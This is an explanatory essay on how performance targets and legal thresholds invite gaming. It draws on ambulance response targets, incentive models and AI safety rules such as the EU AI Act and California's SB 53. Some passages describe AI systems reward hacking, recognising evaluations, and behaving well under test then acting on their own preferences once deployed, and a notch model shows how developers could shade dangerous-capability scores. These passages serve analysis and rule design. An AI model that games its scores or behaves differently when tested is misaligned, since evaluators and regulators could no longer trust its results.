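# Measurable targets and thresholds in regulation: gaming, coercion and the case of AI safety rules

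## Targets, thresholds and the numbers that AI rules use

Governing by number means setting a measured level of performance, size or ability in advance and attaching a reward, penalty or legal duty to it. Hospitals, schools and factories have worked under such numbers for decades, and since 2023 governments have written them into rules for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Some of those subject to the rules respond by doing more of what the rule was meant to encourage, while others change only the number. Much of the research on the subject is about how to tell which of the two happened.

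Ambulance services in England responded faster under a government target, but some also altered their records. From 2002 the government rated each service partly on whether its crews reached 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that 3 of 32 services met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 did in 2004–05. It also reports that staff at around a third of services had "corrected" response times by hand, recording crews who arrived slightly late as on time. The health inspectorate estimated that even the most dramatic corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, so they don't account for most of the gain.

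### What the terms mean

A *target* is a measured level of performance that brings a reward if reached or a punishment if missed. The 75% figure was a target. A *threshold* is a measured level at which a legal or organisational duty starts or stops.

The English scheme, called star ratings, also had a lower threshold with a harsher penalty. A service that reached between 65% and 74% of its urgent calls in time received two penalty points. Below 65% it received six, which were enough by themselves for a rating of zero stars. The government then publicly named the service as failing, and its chief executive might lose the job. For patients, there is hardly any difference between a service at 64.9% and one at 65.1%. Economists call such a threshold a *notch*, a point where a tiny change in the measure causes a large change in penalty or reward. The usual sign of a notch is *bunching*, an unnatural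 cluster of reported results just on the favourable side.

Inspectors found the ambulance corrections by looking for bunching in the response times. The number of responses normally declines unevenly as times get longer, but in the corrected records it jumped at eight minutes. An odd distribution is a reason to investigate but isn't proof, since one service's spikes at every whole minute turned out to come from staff rounding the times they entered by hand.

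A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for what a rule is meant to secure. Ambulance response time, for example, stands in for saving lives. The case for an eight-minute target came largely from Scottish data on cardiac arrests. Of the patients whom crews reached within 14 minutes, 6% survived to leave hospital, and researchers estimated that arrival within eight or five minutes would raise this to between 8% and 10%. Response time is therefore connected to survival, but only loosely, and the cut-off is arbitrary, as all cut-offs are. A crew that arrived one second late missed the target even if it saved the patient. In *What’s Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) borrow a distinction between indicators that work as dials, which can be read off directly, and indicators that work as tin openers, which only give a reason to look inside. Problems tend to start when a rule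 attaches a penalty to an indicator of the second kind.

*Gaming* means changing the measured result without serving the purpose of the measure, by lawful or unlawful means. One form is falsification, such as typing a false arrival time. Other cases break no rule and are harder to classify. Staff alleged that some English ambulance services moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where more calls lie within eight minutes of a depot. This was gaming if rural patients had an equal claim to be reached in time, but not if the aim was to reach as many patients as possible in time. Bevan and Hamblin doubt that the people who framed the policy would have accepted such relocations, but the target itself did not address them.

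Two kinds of gaming are familiar from Soviet industry. *Output distortion* is meeting a target by letting unmeasured performance, most often quality, get worse. The *ratchet effect* is holding back because this year's result sets next year's target. Bevan and Hood repeat a saying that a sensible Soviet factory director would exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

All this makes a met target hard to interpret from above. Bevan and Hood set out four states of affairs that can lie behind the same good report:

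1. Performance is good everywhere.
2. Performance is good where someone measures it and unacceptably poor elsewhere.
3. The figures are accurate, but what people did to produce them defeats the goal behind the target.
4. The organisation missed the target and manipulated the data to hide it.

An official cannot tell these apart from the report alone and needs an independent source of information, such as a patient survey or an audit.

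*Coercion* means making people act by threat, or by withholding something they depend on. It differs from gaming, which acts on a number, and either can occur without the other. Bevan and Hood describe the English regime, which by design threatened chief executives' jobs, as "targets and terror". Such a threat can make ambulances faster, but it can also lead to false records when the pressure is passed down to staff. In the service where inspectors first found corrected times, they attributed the practice mainly to a culture in which staff felt under pressure to record the "right" answer.

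### Pulling up and pushing down

A performance target sets a level that people are expected to reach or exceed. Those who want to meet it with little effort will inflate the measure, so values bunch just above the target. A regulatory trigger imposes a duty above a certain level, which gives anyone who wants to avoid the duty a reason to stay below that level, or appear to, and values bunch just under it.

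Whether a number is called a target or a threshold matters less than which side of it carries the heavier burden. A result just below a trigger is not by itself evidence of gaming. A driver going 54 miles an hour in a 55 zone is doing what the limit is meant to achieve. A company that trains a smaller AI model to avoid a duty may have built a less dangerous model, in which case the rule has worked, or it may have built an equally dangerous one using a method that the rule does not count. The figure is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

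AI developers are unusual in having incentives to score both high and low on tests of much the same skill. A high score on a programming test helps to sell a model, but a high score on a test of whether the model can break into computer systems may oblige the company to add safeguards before selling it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two generalisations come up in almost every discussion of the subject. Both started out as more modest claims than their reputation suggests.

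In the early 1970s central banks began to steer the money supply as a way of controlling inflation. Each bank naturally picked the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the very measures that the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, remarked on this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, in a paper which Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* identifies as "Problems of Monetary Management". His wording was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. (Bevan and Hamblin, like Bevan and Hood, tie the law to British money targets of the 1980s, probably because they cite a 1984 book that contains it.)

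The original evidence for Goodhart's remark was thin, though that doesn't make him wrong. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account evidently in his own words, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It also concedes that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed these relationships anyway. Moreover, if a bank chooses whichever measure has looked steadiest, some of that steadiness was probably luck, and the measure will look worse afterwards even if nobody changes their behaviour.

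The best-known version is Strathern's 1997 restatement: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It drops the "tend to" and turns a claim about the relationship between two quantities into a judgement of the measure itself. The ambulance figures are a counterexample to the strict reading, since the measure still carried a good deal of information after it became a target. *Goodhart’s law* also makes a point missing from the slogan, which is that the authorities who set a target, as well as the people being measured, often have a motive to claim success and may go easy on manipulation when they notice it.

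Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, came to the problem through evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a paper that began as a 1974 conference talk in Hungary, Campbell (1976) proposed what he called pessimistic laws, "at least for the U.S. scene". The first is that the more heavily people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is that heavier use also makes the indicator more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

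Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and hardly any protected the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and money had always depended on votes, while until recently very little had depended on the census. Some police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of other unsolved burglaries, quite possibly including some he had not committed. In Vietnam, American commanders passed pressure for high body counts down to officers in the field, and Campbell linked this to the My Lai massacre.

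That last case shows why Campbell's second law needs separate treatment. It concerns harm to the activity itself, which can happen even when the figures are accurate, whereas Goodhart's law is about a figure no longer indicating what it used to.

### Why rulemakers use numbers anyway

The standard argument against writing a rule's purpose straight into the rule comes from the legal theorist Frederick Schauer, whose speed-limit example appears in a legal article, *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. The purpose of a speed limit is safe driving, which "Drive safely" expresses exactly and "Speed Limit 55" expresses badly. In Schauer's terms, the number is *over-inclusive*, because it forbids some people from driving safely at 60, and *under-inclusive*, because it allows others to drive dangerously at 50. It is still usually the better rule, because drivers know beforehand what will count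 as a breach, police can enforce it consistently, and much less depends on the judgement of the officer on duty.

The drawback of a precise rule is that someone can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred states from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union planned missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down on their target before completing a circuit, so under the treaty's wording they would not have been in orbit. An agreement in 1979 closed the gap.

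Rules that state their purpose directly can work too. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, makes contracts in restraint of trade illegal. But such a rule needs judges or regulators who can recognise a violation. This is a serious obstacle for AI because, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a rigorous science of AI evaluation does not yet exist. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise lawmakers to provide for changing the metric as well as its level.

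Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give a similar explanation for the popularity of thresholds based on computing power, revenue or spending. These quantities only stand in for what matters, which is what a system can do, but they are easier to administer and communicate, and companies can more readily predict whether a rule will apply to them. As with speed limits, that predictability also lets a company plan to stay just below the threshold.

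### The numbers in AI rules

AI rules most often use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and the US government has since rescinded, set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, above which developers had to report to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, as *The Governance Misspecification Problem* records. The lower threshold reflects a judgement that a small biological model may be more worrying than a large general one.

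The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a lower general threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model above this threshold is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that classify it as a systemic risk. The provider may contest the presumption, and the European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

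California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. As enacted, it defines a frontier developer as a company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and follow it. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. Legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills with related aims in 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues. New York has since enacted its RAISE Act.

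The European and Californian compute thresholds differ, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is above the first and below the second. A small company with a very large model would meet California's compute threshold but would not have to publish a framework. Counts of training operations also leave out the computing power a model uses to answer a question, which developers can increase to get better results. Brundage and colleagues give this as one reason why early thresholds, which were based on the first stage of training, have become outdated.

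Developers also set their own *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the developer must apply specified safeguards. A *safety framework* is a developer's published plan that names these thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) rates a model "High" in a risk category if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a broadly similar document.

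These thresholds are written in words. The numbers come from *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and somebody has to decide what score counts as "High".

### From a test to a legal duty

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as its first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI argued that these safeguards apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that this one did not. There were five steps between testing the model and determining whether the safeguards were required,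 and someone or something could in principle alter the outcome at each step.

1. **Choosing the test.** OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relies on proxy evaluations. The company decides which tasks go into such a test and how much time and which tools the model gets. An easy-to-fail test and a hard-to-fail test can both look reasonable.

2. **Running and scoring it.** Here the model itself enters. *Reward hacking* is a model's obtaining a high score by exploiting the scoring and not by doing the task. In a well-known case from 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI agent for points in a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could distort results in the other direction if the model then holds back or behaves unusually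 well. Outside testers have a weak point of their own. Brundage and colleagues observe that their access to future models depends on good relations with the developer, which may press them to soften what they find.

3. **Judging the score against the threshold.** OpenAI supplemented its proxy evaluations with the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Staff in that position can correct a misleading number. They also work for a company with a product to release.

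4. **Reading the framework.** OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous, and used the safety report published with the model to explain that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" autonomy. A developer that writes the threshold can also interpret or amend it, and need not touch the score.

5. **Applying the law.** SB 53 turns the framework into a legal obligation and forbids misleading statements about compliance. At this point the outcome depends on the state's willingness to act, and on whether the company is over the compute and revenue lines to begin with.

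The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without the safeguards. Nolan reports that the complaint was about how to read the framework and how strong the evidence on autonomy was, and that it did not allege a falsified score. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

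## What theory predicts about measured performance

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the choices people make after running a test and before accepting a duty. Economists modelled such choices long before there were AI rules, mostly those of teachers, builders and factory managers. Many of their models are simple enough to work through by hand, and they give fairly definite conditions under which a measured target does good or harm.

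### Paying for half of a job

Suppose a worker has 10 hours to divide between two tasks, and each hour produces one unit of output. The employer can measure the output of only one task. The public needs both, so its benefit equals the smaller of the two outputs. On a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to favour either task and will split the time evenly if asked, which gives the public a benefit of 5. If the employer then pays a bonus for each unit of measured output, only hours spent on that task earn extra money. The worker spends all 10 hours on it, and the public's benefit falls to 0 because the other task produces nothing.

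Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, proved a general version of this. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, and the worker can shift effort freely between that task and the measured one, a fixed wage does better than any bonus. Measuring the measured task more accurately doesn't help, because the bonus would still reward only that task. They use the result to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can't write courtesy or attention to detail into a contract, and a bonus for speed would draw effort away from them. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, and their contracts often reward timely completion.

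Most jobs are less extreme. For a worker who does some of each task, and with an exact measure of the measured one, the best bonus per unit is

b = V₁ − d × V₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the values to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that one more unit of measured work displaces. Say that both kinds of work are worth 1. If each extra unit of measured work displaces a full unit of the other, the best bonus is zero. If it displaces half a unit, the best bonus is 0.5. When the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the bonus should be lower still, since the employer has to compensate the worker for bearing luck.

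The result reverses when the tasks support each other. A teacher who drills basic skills may find it easier to teach higher-order thinking afterwards, in which case d is negative. At d = −0.5 the best bonus is 1.5, more than the measured work is worth by itself. The result depends on whether the tasks compete for the worker's effort. It doesn't help that the public needs both tasks, and in the 10-hour example that need is why the loss was total.

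This result can also reverse when people do little without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy working up to a point and will put in some effort without one. Suppose instead that staff on a fixed wage work only 2 hours, one on each task, and that the public gets the sum of the outputs. The fixed wage then yields 2 and the bonus yields 10. Even if the public still got only the smaller of the two outputs, the bonus would reduce that by only 1. The English ambulance target may be such a case, since very few services were meeting it when it began.

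Besides changing the bonus, employers can change which tasks go into each job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to put the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another, with weak ones. They cite fast-food chains as an example. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus on sales or profit, so they have no reason to neglect the long-term value of the business. This comparison fits the model but doesn't test it, since the facts were already known. The same reasoning would be a case against giving the people at an AI company who judge whether a model is dangerous a bonus for releasing it on time.

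### A duty that starts at 50

A bonus per unit affects everyone who earns it, whereas a notch mostly affects those close to it. Suppose a developer must adopt safeguards costing 10 if its model scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous ability. The developer can under-report the score at a cost of 2 per point, perhaps by paying staff to find a test set-up in which the model does worse. If the model's true score is 53, the developer can spend about 6 to report just under 50 and avoid paying 10 for safeguards. At a true score of 55, under-reporting costs as much as the safeguards, so the developer gains nothing from it. Developers whose models have true scores between 50 and 55 therefore report just under 50, and no reported scores fall between 50 and 55. A developer whose model has a true score of 70 would have to spend 40 to get below 50, so it reports honestly.

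The width of the affected range is the cost of the duty divided by the cost of shading one point. Doubling the cost of the duty to 20 doubles the range to 10 points. A regulator who makes a duty more costly without making evasion harder will therefore get more evasion.

If an audit catches shading with a probability of 0.2 and the penalty is 30, the expected penalty is 6, which reduces the original gain of 10 to 4. Each point of shading costs 2, so shading is worthwhile only up to 2 points, and the range shrinks to true scores between 50 and 52. If developers who are caught must also adopt the safeguards, the range shrinks to 1 point. To eliminate it through penalties alone, the regulator would need to raise the penalty to 50 or catch one shader in three.

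*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same comparison to an Indian data-protection rule. A company complies if complying costs less than ρ(F + L), where F is the fine, L is the loss of reputation and ρ is the chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it. In the paper's illustration, complying costs 100 million rupees, the fine is 2.5 billion, the reputational loss is 1 billion and ρ is 0.15. The expected loss from not complying is then 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying, and it would still exceed that cost if ρ were 3%. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

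That conclusion holds only where the fine is large compared with the cost of compliance. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so even certain detection would deter only violations that save the company less than $1 million plus the cost of any damage to its reputation.

Several weak checks can be as effective as one strong check. In the notch example, three independent checks that each catch a fifth of cases would together catch 49%, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51. The expected penalty would rise to nearly 15, above the cost of the safeguards, and nobody would shade. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives a corresponding bound for AI agents rewarded for measured results: if a detected falsehood isn't profitable, the share of claims that can be profitably false is at most the product of the checks' chances of missing a falsehood. This assumes that the checks are independent,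 which is hard to achieve, because two auditors who read the same logs from the same company will tend to miss the same things.

A clear threshold also helps those who want to operate just inside it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and reward how close to a legal limit to operate. The share of firms that ended up just inside the limit was 36.7% under a vague rule and 41.1% under a clear, machine-readable one, which also led to more harm to consumers. When the simulated regulator moved the limit in response to harm, the harm fell slightly but the clustering hardly changed. Combining randomly varied audits with a direct check on harm worked better on the same audit budget, mostly because of the harm check. The costs and harms of each strategy were assumptions, and operating close to the limit was both cheaper and more harmful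 from the start. The simulation therefore shows that these assumptions are enough to produce clustering, but the percentages don't describe any real industry.

### Which people game, and which learn to

The models so far assume that everyone games targets whenever they benefit from doing so. Bevan and Hood start from the observation that people differ in their willingness to game, and ask what officials must believe about people to govern by targets.

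Governing by target requires, among other things, the belief that the part of performance being measured can represent the whole. Bevan and Hood divide an organisation's priorities into those with good measures, those with poor measures and those with no usable data. Governing by target assumes that it doesn't matter if the organisation neglects the priorities with no usable data and everything that isn't a priority. It also assumes that the good measures are enough, either alone or combined with the poor ones. Bevan and Hood take Holmstrom and Milgrom's work to imply that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will give results free of serious distortion.

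The other belief is that gaming will stay small, which depends partly on how officials set the target. If they raise the target to match past output, a manager who could produce 120 units against a target of 100 will stop at about 105, because producing 120 now would mean missing the target in any later year that went slightly worse. This is the ratchet effect. Officials can avoid it by setting one fixed target for everybody, regardless of past results. But then a manager who could easily produce 120 gains nothing by exceeding 100 and may let performance slide towards it, while those below 100 strain to reach it. Bevan and Hood call this a *threshold effect*. Officials could reduce it by basing targets on past results, but that would make the ratchet effect worse. An AI regulator that tightened its safety requirements to match the best result yet achieved would face the same choice, since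 it would give developers a reason not to show their best.

How much gaming occurs depends on the managers. Bevan and Hood distinguish four types of manager and give an example of each from English health care.

| Type | Attitude and behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saints | May not share all of the officials' goals, but volunteer their own failures | A London hospital trust suspended its own heart and lung transplants in 2000 after two runs of bad results |
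| Honest triers | Broadly share the goals, and neither volunteer failures nor doctor figures | A Bristol hospital did not hide very high death rates in children's heart surgery |
| Reactive gamers | Broadly share the goals, but game when they have reason and opportunity | Under a target to see patients within 48 hours, many local bodies refused bookings further ahead |
| Rational maniacs | Reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they do | Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients and seemed able to stop when he sensed suspicion |

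Governments want targets because honest figures can describe terrible performance, as the Bristol case shows. Bevan and Hood argue that a target regime can work only if saints and honest triers make up most of the population and continue to do so, or if the good measures cover so much of the work that gaming can do little damage.

Bevan and Hood doubt that honest managers will stay honest under a target. If two ambulance services both reach 73% of urgent calls in time, just short of the target, one might report 73% and take the penalty while the other alters a few records, reports 76% and keeps its chief executive. The honest service then learns that it would have done better by cheating. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If they are right, the share of honest managers depends partly on the target, and a short pilot could show less gaming than the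 permanent scheme because honest managers haven't yet seen that gaming is rewarded. They propose this as a mechanism and don't estimate how fast it works or how many managers never give in to it.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Measurement can fail even when everyone is honest. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can see only a proxy for it, and who permits whatever scores above a cut-off on the proxy. They then categorize the ways the proxy can fail to track the goal.

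The simplest is *regressional*. If a score equals true quality plus random error, choosing the highest scores also favors products with large positive errors. Suppose an agency licenses products on a safety test, and true safety and test error follow normal distributions with the same spread. A product that scores 20 points above average is then, on average, only 10 points safer than average. If the agency takes the scores at face value, it will overestimate the safety of the products it chooses, even though nobody cheated. This problem affects every inexact measure, and may have affected the central banks of the 1970s.

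*Extremal* failure occurs when the proxy moves outside the range in which anyone has checked it. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Similarly, a regulator who learned how ability rises with training compute from models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations cannot be sure that the relationship holds for models trained with a hundred times as much compute.

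A *causal* failure comes from the regulator's own intervention. Suppose careful companies tend to write thorough safety documents and also to make safe products. The documents are then a fair indicator of safety. If the regulator requires thorough documents from every company, it can no longer use them to tell which companies are careful. This can happen even if every company complies in good faith. Manheim and Garrabrant give a milder case in which a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking. Scores on two tests may both rise, but the correlation between them weakens, so raising either score further achieves less.

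Only the *adversarial* variant involves gaming in the field's usual sense, because it requires an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which, as Manheim and Garrabrant put it, "supposedly" led people to breed cobras. Campbell's confessing burglars are an example closer to regulation, as is any developer who manipulates a score in the notch model. An agent can also act before the regulator does, by selecting for something it knows will score well on the coming measure.

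The variants need different remedies. Fines and audits can deter an adversary, but they have no effect on random error. A regulator who treats every disappointing result as cheating will punish people for bad luck. Random error requires better or repeated measurement, while an extremal failure requires checking the proxy again in the new range. In practice the variants occur together, and Manheim and Garrabrant expect all of them to matter more as the pressure on a measure grows, which is why they consider them especially important for AI.

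Ordinary learning can produce much the same gap between scores and true ability as deliberate gaming. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI companies that don't know exactly how each benchmark weights abilities. They guess from its stated scope, correct the guess when a score surprises them, and direct research towards whatever they think benchmarks reward and customers value. Scores and true ability still diverge, although the simulation includes no cheating strategy.

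### A safety floor that lowers safety

A rule can also fail when the measure is perfect and everybody complies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer that builds an AI model with some level of safety and a specialist, such as a health-care firm, that then adds to it. The two companies share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety and imposes strict penalties for missing it.

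In the basic example, each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 1, which the companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds 0.25, so the product ends up with 0.5. Suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to make sure the product reaches 0.4. The developer knows the specialist must meet that requirement however little the developer adds, so it can add nothing and still collect half of the revenue. It then earns 0.20, compared with 0.1875 without the rule. The specialist adds the full 0.4 and stops there, which leaves the product less safe than it was without the rule.

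Only weak floors have this effect. Below 0.375, the developer gains nothing by free-riding and the rule changes nothing. A floor somewhat above 0.5 raises safety. The harmful floors are just below the level of safety the market already provided, and a cautious legislator might well choose one because it looks harmless.

Safety floors on both companies can make everybody better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the total to 1, safety doubles and each company's gain from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without the rule, the companies couldn't commit to each other to reach these levels, because each does better by cutting back while the other keeps contributing to safety.

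Laufer and colleagues prove that a floor can backfire in any such game that meets four conditions. Costs must be quadratic, as in the example. The two companies must share revenue in a fixed proportion. The market must already reward some safety, because otherwise there would be no safety to lose. Investing in safety must not make performance too much more expensive. The proofs cover one developer and one specialist, with no competitors, and assume the specialist can only add safety, although in practice adapting a model sometimes weakens its safeguards. Floors on the developer alone never backfire in their model. The European and Californian duties for the largest models fall on the developer, so this argument is weaker against them than against rules aimed at those who deploy AI in hospitals or banks.

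### Models of AI testing

Most other formal work of 2025 and 2026 drops the assumption that the regulator can see everything. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator who can observe only a system's results. Suppose a medical AI service must be more than 65% accurate for each of two groups of patients. A company has one model that is 90% accurate for the first group and 50% for the second, and another with those figures reversed. Either model alone would fail. If the company sends each query to one of the two at random, the service is 70% accurate for each group and passes, although neither model has improved.

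The regulator can't simply forbid this, because from the outside the mixture looks the same as a single model with 70% accuracy for both groups. Singh and colleagues prove that a rule can keep out every failing provider and keep in every compliant one only if any random mixture of failing models also fails (formally, the set of failing results must be closed and convex). A minimum average accuracy meets this condition, but a rule that requires providers to satisfy every item on a checklist typically doesn't. The proof assumes that providers enter the market whenever they expect to profit. Each group of patients does get 70% accuracy on average, so whether the mixture counts as gaming depends on the rule's purpose.

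In some models the AI system itself is a player. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator tests an AI system whose aims may conflict with the evaluator's, then decides whether to deploy it. In the illustrative payoffs, the system gets 1 if it takes its preferred action after deployment and 0 if it isn't deployed. A system that recognises the test can behave well during it and then always take its preferred action once deployed. A system that can't tell testing from deployment must follow the same rule in both. If it takes its preferred action with probability p, and the evaluator deploys it only if it doesn't take that action in the test, the probability that it is deployed and then takes the action is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The value of a test in this game therefore depends heavily on whether the system can recognise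 it.

Developers can also influence what a test measures. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models firms that shift a benchmark towards abilities where they have an advantage. It finds that the incentive to do this grows with the stakes attached to scores and with how open the benchmark's design is to outside influence. A regulator who ties a legal duty to an existing benchmark raises those stakes.

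The scoring rule affects how hard a test is to game, much as the cost per point did in the notch example. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examines how many parts of a test a developer would have to train on to change its model's rank. On MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects, the median is 16 subjects if models are ranked by average score and 44.5 if they are ranked by the share of rivals they beat in each subject.

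Developers competing on a shared score can still produce different models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which developers divide their investment among abilities to beat rivals as often as possible. As in the multitask model, developers don't invest specifically in abilities that carry no weight in the comparison. Among the abilities that count, developers with similar technology end up with similar strengths, while those with different advantages can stay different. These predictions are consistent with data from LM Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. Developers improved most where they lagged behind competitors but kept their particular strengths.

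These models predict the direction of gaming and the conditions for it, but its size depends on quantities that researchers have to measure. The 5-point range in the notch example assumes that shading costs 2 a point. At 10 a point the range would be 1 point wide, and at 0.5 it would be 20 points wide. Researchers can estimate such quantities from bunching in real records or by experiment, as in a trial with auditors in Gujarat, India.

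*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests whether AI developers train heavily for the benchmarks they advertise, in which case their models should look better on those benchmarks than on others. It separates benchmarks on which a leading developer has publicly reported a score from those on which none has, estimates models' abilities from each set, and compares the difference with what random splits produce. The difference was not statistically significant. The effect may be too small for the method to detect, or developers may also train for tests they never report, which would hide it.

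## Experiments that assigned targets and incentives

Ordinary records rarely show how much difference a target made. Officials tend to set targets where performance is bad, and bad performance often recovers without help. Some researchers have avoided this problem by choosing at random who faces a target. Other influences then affect both groups about equally, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the target. To tell whether people improved or only their numbers did, researchers also need a second measure that isn't rewarded.

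### Students marking their own work

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) had 154 undergraduates make words from seven letters in each of seven one-minute rounds. They told one group to do its best. They gave a second group a goal of nine words per round, which about a tenth of students in a pilot study could reach. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it. Students in this group started with an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills and had to hand back whatever they hadn't earned.

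Afterwards the students checked their own work with a dictionary and marked whether they had made nine valid words in each round. They put their workbooks and claims in separate sealed boxes, so they had good reason to think nobody could compare the two. But an extra round had used a different set of letters for each student, which let the researchers match claims to workbooks without learning anyone's name.

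In the do-your-best group, 10.5% of students overstated their results at least once, compared with 22.7% of those with an unpaid goal and 30.2% of those with a paid one. Most students in every group were honest. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals could easily be chance. The evidence that an unpaid goal by itself leads to lying is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests, since it comes from ten of the 44 students with that goal and is statistically significant only on the more lenient, one-sided test. The result for the paid goal is stronger. Carelessness doesn't explain it, because careless students should have understated their results about as often as they overstated them, and students with goals did not.

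The false claims were mostly about near misses. When students had made exactly eight valid words, those with a paid goal claimed nine 48% of the time, compared with 34% for those with an unpaid goal and 15% for those with no goal. The notch model predicts much the same pattern because it assumes that a bigger lie costs more money, but in this experiment a student five words short could tick the same box as a student one word short at no extra cost. Schweitzer and colleagues think that a small lie is easier to justify to oneself and that a near miss is harder to admit. Students did seem to be restrained by conscience, because only one took a dollar that they hadn't claimed to earn, although anyone with an envelope could have kept all the money.

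The paid goal may also have produced real improvement. Students who had it actually reached nine words in 24% of rounds and claimed to in 33%. In the do-your-best group, the figures were 12% and 13.5%. Someone who saw only the claims would think the paid goal raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points, but the true difference was about 12. Even that difference is uncertain, because the average number of valid words didn't differ significantly between the groups. The one-minute limit probably made the goal less useful than usual, because goals work largely by making people persist.

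Psychologists disagree about how much weight such results deserve. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, whose 1990 review covered nearly 400 studies of goal setting, defended the practice against its critics in 2009. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, replied that goals, like a strong medicine, have real benefits but also systematic side effects. The kind of goal may matter too. In laboratory and field studies, Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, found that learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance, while harder outcome goals made unethical behaviour worse.

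### Two bonus schemes for teachers

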